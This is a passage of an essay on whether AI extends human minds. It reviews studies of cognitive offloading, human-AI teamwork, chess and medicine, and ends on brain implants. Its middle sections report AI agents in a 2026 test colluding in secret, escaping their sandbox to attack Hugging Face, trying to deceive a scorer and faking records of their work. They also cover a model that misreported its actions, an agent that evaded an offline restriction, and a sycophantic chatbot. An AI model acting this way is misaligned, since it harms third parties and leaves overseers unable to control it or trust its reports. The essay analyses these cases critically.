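*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, attracted more public attention than any of these studies. Its 54 participants wrote short essays over three sessions, a third using ChatGPT, a third using a search engine and a third using neither. Kosmyna's team recorded electrical activity at the scalp with EEG and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

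Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the other group, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up when people let AI do their thinking.

Stankovic and colleagues published a comment criticising the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in how the paper reported its results. The fourth session is especially weak evidence because it compared two groups of about nine people each. One group was writing without help for the first time in the study, while the other had already done so three times, so practice alone could account for a difference. EEG connectivity also doesn't measure how well someone thinks, since an experienced driver's brain may work less hard than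 a learner's.

The failure to quote is easier to interpret. A writer who can't recall a sentence of her essay minutes after finishing it probably didn't compose much of it, which suggests she handed the task to the tool rather than thinking with it. The study can't show that ChatGPT damaged anyone's ability to write, because that would require a lasting difference between people whose practice was otherwise the same.

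### Following a chatbot that is wrong

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. They distinguish offloading, where a person uses a tool strategically but keeps reasoning, from "cognitive surrender", where the person adopts the machine's answer with little scrutiny. Their theory adds AI to psychology's fast and slow thinking as a System 3 that operates outside the brain.

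Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. One well-known question asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o on the same page, which they could use or ignore. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short explanation.

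The first study had 359 participants. The 121 without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. If accurate and faulty answers were equally common, accuracy rose less, by about 5 percentage points to about 51%. This fits an older finding, recounted in *Doom Researching*, that people who search the internet overestimate how much they themselves know. AI advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy.

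Shaw and Nave then tried to change the result. In the second study, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy whether or not the chatbot was right. In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they had asked for, while people without payment or feedback rejected 20.0%. But they still got 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they did without it.

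The 80% figure should be read with caution, because the faulty chatbot gave the same mistake that people tend to make by themselves, and some of those who "followed" it would have given that answer unaided. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because it comes from a comparison with people who had no chatbot. Trusting the chatbot was also reasonable, since the participants had not been told that Shaw and Nave had sabotaged it, and a normal chatbot would have made far fewer errors on puzzles this familiar. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

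These experiments show dependence but didn't test for lost skill. They also make automatic trust look like a worse condition for an extended mind, because the people who came closest to trusting automatically were those whose accuracy rose and fell most with an outside source the experimenters controlled.

### Removing the person

Many studies of AI at work compare how well people do with and without it. That comparison can't show what the people add, because the AI might have done even better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore collected experiments that had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They searched 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 74 that qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 separate results. They called it augmentation when the pair beat the human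 alone, and synergy (which other writers call complementarity) when it beat both the human alone and the AI alone.

Their measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary. On average, the pairs beat humans alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In the typical experiment, someone who cared only about the score would therefore have done best to choose either the human or the AI.

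The result depended heavily on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. When the humans did, the pair beat them by 0.46. When the AI did, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

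Two experiments with the same design and similar participants compared people, an AI, and the two working together. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The pair did better than the AI alone only on the task where people were more accurate than the AI.

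The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better partner when they chose between fixed options, and slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative work was not statistically significant by itself, and only 34 of the results concerned creative tasks. Researchers had put much effort into showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither made a significant difference.

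Nearly all of these experiments tested systems much weaker than current ones. The researchers also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, where combining them may matter most. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how a particular human-machine pair will perform today. The finding about relative strength is more useful because it concerns what happens as the machine becomes the stronger partner.

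### When a person can improve on a better machine

Arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a person answers 70% of questions correctly and a machine 90%, and their errors are independent, meaning the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the machine is. Both are right on 63% of questions (0.7 × 0.9). Only the machine is right on 27% (0.3 × 0.9), and only the person on 7% (0.7 × 0.1). Both are wrong on the remaining 3%.

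When the person and the machine agree, the team gives their shared answer. When they disagree, the person chooses between the two answers. If she chooses correctly in a fraction *a* of the cases where exactly one is right, the team's accuracy is 0.63 + 0.34*a*. To beat the machine's 0.90, *a* must be greater than 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79%.

A person who always sided with the machine would reach that figure, since the machine is right in 27 of every 34 such cases. To improve the team, she has to overrule the machine correctly more often than she overrules it wrongly. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the figure rises to 0.297 ÷ 0.304, or about 98%.

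| Machine's accuracy | Only the machine is right | Only the person is right | How often she must pick correctly to beat the machine | Best accuracy the team could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 14% | 63% | 94% |
| 90% | 27% | 7% | 79% | 97% |
| 95% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 89% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 29.7% | 0.7% | 98% | 99.7% |

On 1,000 questions, the 99%-accurate machine makes ten mistakes, and the person would have been right about seven of them. She would have to pick those seven out of the 304 questions that only one of them gets right. If she finds all seven but wrongly overrules the machine eight times, the team does worse than the machine alone.

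The same calculation fits the experiments with hotel reviews and birds. Assuming that errors were independent, people judging reviews chose correctly in about 60% of the cases where only the person or only the AI was right, but they needed 69% to match the AI. People classifying birds chose correctly in about 86% of such cases and needed only 61% to improve on their unaided score.

The calculation makes several assumptions besides independence. It treats all mistakes as equally serious, although a doctor who caught only the machine's fatal errors might be worth having even if the team's overall accuracy fell. It also assumes that the person learns nothing new when she and the machine disagree. In practice she could order another test, or the machine could provide a confidence estimate, and either would help her spot its mistakes. Finally, it assumes that the team uses her only to judge finished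 answers.

Shared errors make it harder for her to improve on the machine. Suppose both are wrong on 6% of questions instead of 3%, with their individual accuracies unchanged. Then only the machine is right on 24% and only the person on 4%, so the bar rises from 79% to 86% and the best possible team reaches 94% instead of 97%. If she makes every mistake that the machine makes, she can't improve on it. If their mistakes never coincide, the bar falls to 75% and the best possible team reaches 100%.

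People and machines are likely to share errors where a system has learned misconceptions from human writing. People can also pick up a machine's errors by reading its answer first. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who adopted the faulty chatbot's answers did not give independent opinions, so their agreement was not evidence that the chatbot was right. Asking people to write down their own answers before they see the machine's would protect some of their independence.

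### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is a well-known case of humans and machines working as a team. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov tried a new form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Because both players had computers to calculate for them, Kasparov's superior calculation no longer gave him the same advantage.

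In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. In a 2010 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov recalled that human–computer teams beat even the strongest machines playing alone. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers. They were far weaker players than some of the grandmasters they beat, but they were good at getting the programs to examine positions deeply and at deciding which program's analysis to rely on. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

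In terms of the sum above, Cramton and Stephen were excellent judges, and chess programs at the time still made mistakes a person could recognise. Programs gave different answers in some kinds of position, and people who had studied their weaknesses knew which one to trust.

As the programs improved, there was less for people to correct. Mixed teams still won more games than unaided programs at a freestyle event in 2014, by 53 to 42. But tournament entrants differed in their programs, computers and people, so the results don't isolate the human contribution or show when it disappeared. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself and had beaten Stockfish, then one of the best programs. Since then the top programs have become so strong that a person who overrules one during a game is much more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct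 one.

Correspondence chess gives players days for each move and lets them use computers, so it shows what a person can still add when given plenty of time. By the early 2020s, the great majority of games in its top events ended in draws. Some players say that careful human guidance still matters, but even if they are right, it now rarely changes a result.

For some years after a machine could beat the world chess champion, people could still help machines play better, but later they mostly could not. Someone looking at chess in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that teams of people and machines would stay ahead of machines alone. But chess has a fixed goal and exact rules, and few jobs are like that. In other fields, how long people can still help may depend on how often they know something the machine doesn't.

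### Newer trials in medicine

Doctors often know things a machine doesn't, because they can examine the patient. That advantage disappears when researchers give both the same written case. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

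The doctors may have clung to their first ideas, or they may not have known how to question the system. Shaw and Nave's participants made the opposite mistake and trusted the machine too much. Vaccaro and colleagues mention both tendencies in the research they reviewed, and either one keeps the team from doing as well as its stronger member would alone.

Members of the public did worse still in a 2025 trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify a likely condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Chatbots given the full descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left out important details, and others misread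 or ignored correct suggestions. The failure lay largely in the interaction between person and chatbot, which would have to work well in any merger of humans and AI.

Dividing the work in advance seems more promising than asking a person to review the machine's answers. In a Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, while in standard screening two radiologists read every image. The AI-supported group had 44% fewer readings and 29% more detected cancers. But the trial had no software-only group, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave human and AI separate parts of a task from the start, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

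Gutoreva and colleagues cite studies in which such complementary designs outperformed both unstructured use of AI and full automation. They add that the task must offer some complementarity. If the machine becomes better at every part of the task, a fixed division of labour gives the person something to do without improving the result.

### A coupling that runs one way

Pupils do worse than before when they lose GPT Base, and no human player today could match a top chess program without using a program of her own. The chess program plays just as well without a human partner. Clark and Chalmers describe coupling as a two-way link, so removing either side should matter. If only the person does worse when the two are separated, the coupling runs one way.

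Someone who uses the removal test to show that a chatbot is part of a person's thinking has to apply it to the person as well. Where the machine is clearly better, the person contributes nothing to the pair's performance by that test. Performance then gives nobody a reason to keep her involved, though this doesn't prove that she isn't part of the system. A healthy person can live well after donating a kidney, but the kidney was certainly part of her. People who cite their helplessness without their devices as evidence that the two have merged are describing only their dependence on the devices, not the devices' dependence on them.

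In many tasks, people and AI still help each other. Each improved the other's results in classifying birds, and current systems are much better at some parts of most jobs than at others. One-way coupling depends on the particular pair and task, and it becomes more common as machines improve.

Defenders of the merger view can reply that people set the aim, a contribution that accuracy scores don't measure. Shaw and Nave chose the puzzles, the Turkish teachers decided what pupils should learn, and people wrote the rules that make checkmate a win in chess. A score only makes sense once someone has decided what counts as success. Some aims also have no correct answer that a better machine could get closer to. If a woman would rather live near her sister than earn more, she isn't making a mistake that a system could correct by recommending the better-paid job.

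The reply is correct that a person can matter to a result without making it more accurate. But clients also set aims for their architects, so setting aims is weak evidence that a person and a machine have merged. Choosing an aim well takes some understanding of what is possible, and enforcing it takes the ability to notice when the result falls short. The pupils who used GPT Base wanted to learn mathematics and didn't notice that they were learning less. A machine also doesn't need its user to keep supplying an aim once it has one. A chess program plays for checkmate under rules that people settled centuries ago, and it would continue even if nobody who cared about chess were watching.

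## Observation of AI agents in use

In the trials, experimenters chose the machine, the task and when to take the machine away. Outside the laboratory, companies mostly make those choices, and an agent may work for days without anyone reading its output as it works. Nobody can randomise such events, so observing them rarely isolates a cause. But observation covers things the trials left out, including the company that runs the assistant.

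### The company behind the assistant

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users who were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed its model's sycophancy on several training changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small comparison test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

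By this account, nobody set out to exploit anyone, and the ratings came from users. But approving individual pleasant answers is different from wanting an adviser who flatters you. If ChatGPT was part of its regular users' minds, OpenAI altered the minds of a great many people over a weekend, and most of them had no way to notice.

GPT-4o kept a devoted following after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch, but restored it to paying users within days because so many users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) gives an estimate of 800,000 people affected.

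Bye and Kuhlmann write that these users, by their own accounts, understood what they had been talking to. The exchanges mattered to them, and commentators treated their protests as proof of an unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann object that this leaves the users no way to argue back, since every protest counts as another symptom. They appeal to cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking without interference. Their argument doesn't need the extended mind thesis, because they hold that even if a chatbot only supports someone's reasoning from outside, a company that disrupts that reasoning owes a justification in proportion to what it cuts off. They add that the loss isn't made up for by saved memories, which preserve facts about the user and not the working exchange.

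This is persuasive as a demand for reasons, but less so where Bye and Kuhlmann treat users as often uniquely placed to show whether their reliance is healthy. Users know best what their conversations were like, but the Turkish pupils who learned less with GPT Base hadn't noticed the difference, and ChatGPT's users rated flattery highly. A company can also have good reasons to retire a model. A proportionate response might be long notice and some way to keep using the model elsewhere, without obliging the company to run it forever.

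Whoever is right about that, OpenAI made the decision. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but the stationer who sold it couldn't recall it. Chalmers has written that if a phone is part of its owner, stealing it is closer to assault than to theft. In *The ethics of extension* (2026), Will Stronge, who heads the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, says he thinks Clark and Chalmers overlook the companies that decide what the phone does. He asks what it means to pay a monthly rent on part of one's mind, or to find advertisements in it.

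Stronge accepts that people are natural-born cyborgs and thinks the open questions are how and for what purposes. He wants public funding, open standards and cooperative ownership for the tools people think with, and he wants assistants to run on the user's own device. Running locally would have protected the people who lost GPT-4o, because nobody can retire a model stored on someone else's computer. It would do less about agents that depart from their instructions, since they can do that on any hardware.

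### Agents without a user

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program and bring back hidden text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found a way to leave one another messages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data.

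For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody had told the agents to communicate with each other or to join the attack.

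Many of the agents had drawn tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents soon found a shortcut to the hidden text. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed with the shortcut days earlier.

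The episode fits poorly with the idea that AI extends the people who use it, because the agents had no user. OpenAI's staff started them, and from then on the agents recruited one another, divided the work, and issued orders and vetoes. One agent that found evidence of the breach wrote in its reasoning, "We can notify? No user." In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. Some reported problems to the other agents instead, as if the group were the authority. Clark holds that the human organism assembles and maintains an extended mind, and no human was doing so here.

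OpenAI's staff weren't following events either. One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board during training in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what it meant. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut them out. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

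Defenders of the cyborg claim can fairly reply that they were talking about assistants, and that test agents are nobody's extension. So the incident can't show that a personal assistant is separate from its user. But about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that the public could also use. The same model can help someone draft a letter or work in a group that contains no people. Whether it extends anybody depends on how it is deployed, so "AI is an extension of us" can't be true of AI in general.

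### Mistakes in a task, or aims of their own?

The agents may only have been trying too hard to complete their task. OpenAI said early on that they had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, since communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are all useful to a system trying very hard to complete its task.

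Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The reasons overlap, but nearly all were ultimately about passing the test.

Excessive devotion to a task explains other findings less well. Among the same 100 agents, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour that came from other agents, and 21 gave helping the group as a reason. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which devotion to those tasks can't explain. Another agent stopped because the action it was considering would do unauthorised harm, then carried on when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI itself reports that some agents stopped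 reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the collective.

OpenAI's best guess is that the habit of cooperating without permission came from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. On that view, the group's aims were a by-product of training, and no agent had a secret plan. A system can still have a goal that nobody planned. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure what the models could do, but the agents pursued a passing score, and when the intended route was blocked, they went through another company's servers.

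The charitable reading is therefore very useful for deciding what to repair, but it has little bearing on the continuity claim. If an employee burgles a rival's office to finish a report on time, he has no private agenda and his employer may have to answer for the burglary, but nobody would call it part of the employer's own thinking.

The agents' reasoning also shows that ignorance of the limits was not the main problem. Many wrote that the attack lay outside their assignment, and a few declined to take part. One justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". This written reasoning is more direct evidence than investigators of a human crime usually have, but it doesn't settle motive, because it may leave out some of what determines a model's actions. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI to classify the 100 agents and had no time to check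 the classifications closely. They found that the classifying model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too favorable to the agents.

At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, apparently aimed at the automatic scorer and not at people. Still, people who delegate work to an agent often have to judge it by the records it leaves, which are less reliable if the agent can change them.

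### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

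Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to ease off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

People want agents to be persistent, because an agent that gives up at every obstacle saves them little work. But when one approach is blocked, a persistent agent looks for another, and people often set limits by blocking an approach, for example by refusing a permission or leaving a machine offline. The agent then has to work out whether an obstacle is a difficulty to overcome or a prohibition to respect. Inaccurate reports are a problem for the view that the agent is part of the user's mind, because a user who has to check whether her agent did what it reported can't rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook.

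The decision is also evidence that people were still in charge, since OpenAI found the fault before release and chose to delay. By September it was reacting faster than in the summer, when it had taken weeks to see the significance of the first signs. On 20 September, during training, an agent based on a different model got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That is still a long time for software that can take many actions a minute. The people in charge were OpenAI's staff, so anyone who later relied on such a model would depend on their judgement.

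### How typical are these cases?

Millions of people give agents ordinary work, such as repairing a program or comparing prices, and nobody writes a report when an agent does as it was told. Most use probably stays within instructions. The July tests were unusual because OpenAI ran them without many of the protections it gives customers. When it later recreated the conditions, it found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran both checks on its own products after the event.

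In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, OpenAI describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Both findings can be correct, because how often an agent oversteps depends heavily on its task and surroundings.

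The Hugging Face percentages depend heavily on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the message board were a small minority, about 6% if there were 20,000. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Neither percentage measures the risk to an ordinary user. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and companies can disclose only what they notice.

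Even a low rate could be a serious problem. If people delegated 50 million tasks a day and agents seriously exceeded their limits in one in a million, there would be 50 such cases every day, some of them in hospitals or banks.

### What people still do

The fullest public figures on how people and agents share work come from AI companies, which use their own models more intensively than almost anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

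"Leads" here means that Claude runs the work under human supervision, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the research happens without people. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude might overstate or understate its own contribution. The figure also doesn't measure how important each contribution was. The person who chooses which experiment to run may spend ten minutes on a project that takes an agent two days.

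In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai summarises figures that Anthropic gave investors in papers for its planned stock-market flotation. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work than writing code line by line.

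It's hard to see how human review could keep up. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reading a colleague's code. Reading 45 times as much with the same care would take 22 and a half hours. Some of the new code is surely routine, and automated tests catch many faults, but engineers have to close the rest of the gap by reading less carefully or letting AI do the reading. Anthropic lists code review among its uses of Claude.

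The Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty. Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read in the time available, so the investigators gave the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could, but they acknowledge that in practice they had to defer substantially to the agents. They couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of it. They could not have investigated on that scale without the agents, but using them meant that the human check relied partly on a model under suspicion.

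METR has since published an outside estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with much uncertainty. It found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

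Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement.

In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Enthusiasm may explain part of the gap between 12 and 1.9, but both figures can also be true of the same company. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. The unchanged half might be choosing the question, waiting for experiments to finish or checking results.

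Suppose for simplicity that the slow half is all human work. Doubling the AI's speed on its half would raise the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 1.9, while giving the AI half of the remaining human work would raise it to 3.2. A company in a race therefore gains much more by reducing the human work than by making the AI faster, and some of the human work is supervision. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but the company told investors that it expects to get substantially more out of Claude in developing AI models.

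## Brain implants and the argument from bandwidth

Musk accepts that machines are outpacing people, and he attributes much of this to the slow connection between them. People type and speak slowly, while a computer can carry out trillions of instructions in a second. He proposes a brain implant that would carry information between a person and a computer much faster than typing or speech can.

### Musk's third layer

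Musk pictures the brain as a set of layers, in which an AI layer would sit on top of the cortex and the limbic system. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he argued that phones and computers already form such a layer but that the link to it is slow. He estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His estimate is roughly right, since someone who speaks 15,000 words a day conveys about one bit per second if each character of English carries about one bit.

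If AI can communicate at terabits per second, Musk said, dealing with a human will be "like talking to a tree". Someone who wants to make a plant happy can do little when it gives so few signs of what it needs. A far faster brain implant would let people tell AI much more about what they want, so the human and digital layers would work as one system. AI would then serve the older layers as the cortex serves the limbic system, which would make AI easier to control.

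Musk has made this claim with varying confidence. In a 2017 speech in Dubai, which Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют* quotes, he said a fast link might solve the control problem. By 2024 he said it "may help with AI safety" but was no panacea. He still thought implants could raise human output by a factor of a thousand or even a million, perhaps reaching a megabit per second within five years. Axios' *Elon Musk* also quotes him as wanting to stop governments and large corporations from monopolising digital intelligence.

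### Implants in late 2026

Only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, the latest count it has published. In July 2024, Musk predicted that a thousand people would have the implant by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

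Neuralink's surgical robot inserts fine threads of electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. When the participant tries to move a hand, software translates the resulting signals into cursor movements. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, is paralysed from the neck down and used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. After the operation, some threads pulled out of his brain, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control. Neuralink says it has since improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and seen no serious harm from the device, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements. No health authority has approved the implant for general use.

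Able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, by Neuralink's figures. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 bits per second in his first week. The rate is based on choices between targets on a screen. Picking one of 32 equally likely targets conveys 5 bits, so two correct picks a second equal 10 bits per second. Some participants have also typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, with a letter assigned to each finger.

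Independent teams have reported comparable results. In the academic BrainGate trial, two people with paralysis typed at home by attempting finger movements. The faster typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Decoding attempted speech can be quicker. In 2023 a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute from a woman with the motor neurone disease ALS, but with a large vocabulary the system got about a quarter of her words wrong.

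Neuralink's own speech trial aims for 140 words a minute, the pace of conversation. In October 2026 its engineers spent three days at one participant's home and connected his implant to his phone so that he could call his wife with a synthetic voice. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that they also let him command an AI agent running on Grok, a model from another of Musk's companies. This is the closest anyone has come to the merger Musk describes, but it is a prototype with one user, and Neuralink has published no figures for its speed or accuracy. The implant replaces a keyboard, and the agent still runs on a computer outside his head.

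Neuralink's competitors in brain implants include Synchron, Precision Neuroscience and Paradromics. The first participant in Paradromics' speech trial is a 68-year-old woman in Michigan. The company advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second, which measures how much information the device can carry, not how fast a person can express herself through it.

All these results come from people who had lost movement or speech. Plans for healthy users are much less advanced, partly because few people would accept brain surgery for convenience. Merge Labs, whose backers include Altman and OpenAI, has raised $252 million to develop an ultrasound interface, but it has not said what products it will offer. Bridge Neurotech, which grew out of the same non-profit research group as Merge Labs, wants to read brain activity through the skull with ultrasound that tracks blood flow. Blood flow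 lags neural activity by a second or more, so the method may suit monitoring better than fast communication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted a merger of humans and machines, now advises Subsense, a start-up that wants users to inhale nanoparticles. Subsense showed a headset that didn't work at its September event, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

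### Ten bits a second

Musk assumes that people have far more to communicate than their mouths and fingers can deliver. Zheng and Meister (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, where they estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. For example, a skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English carries only about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

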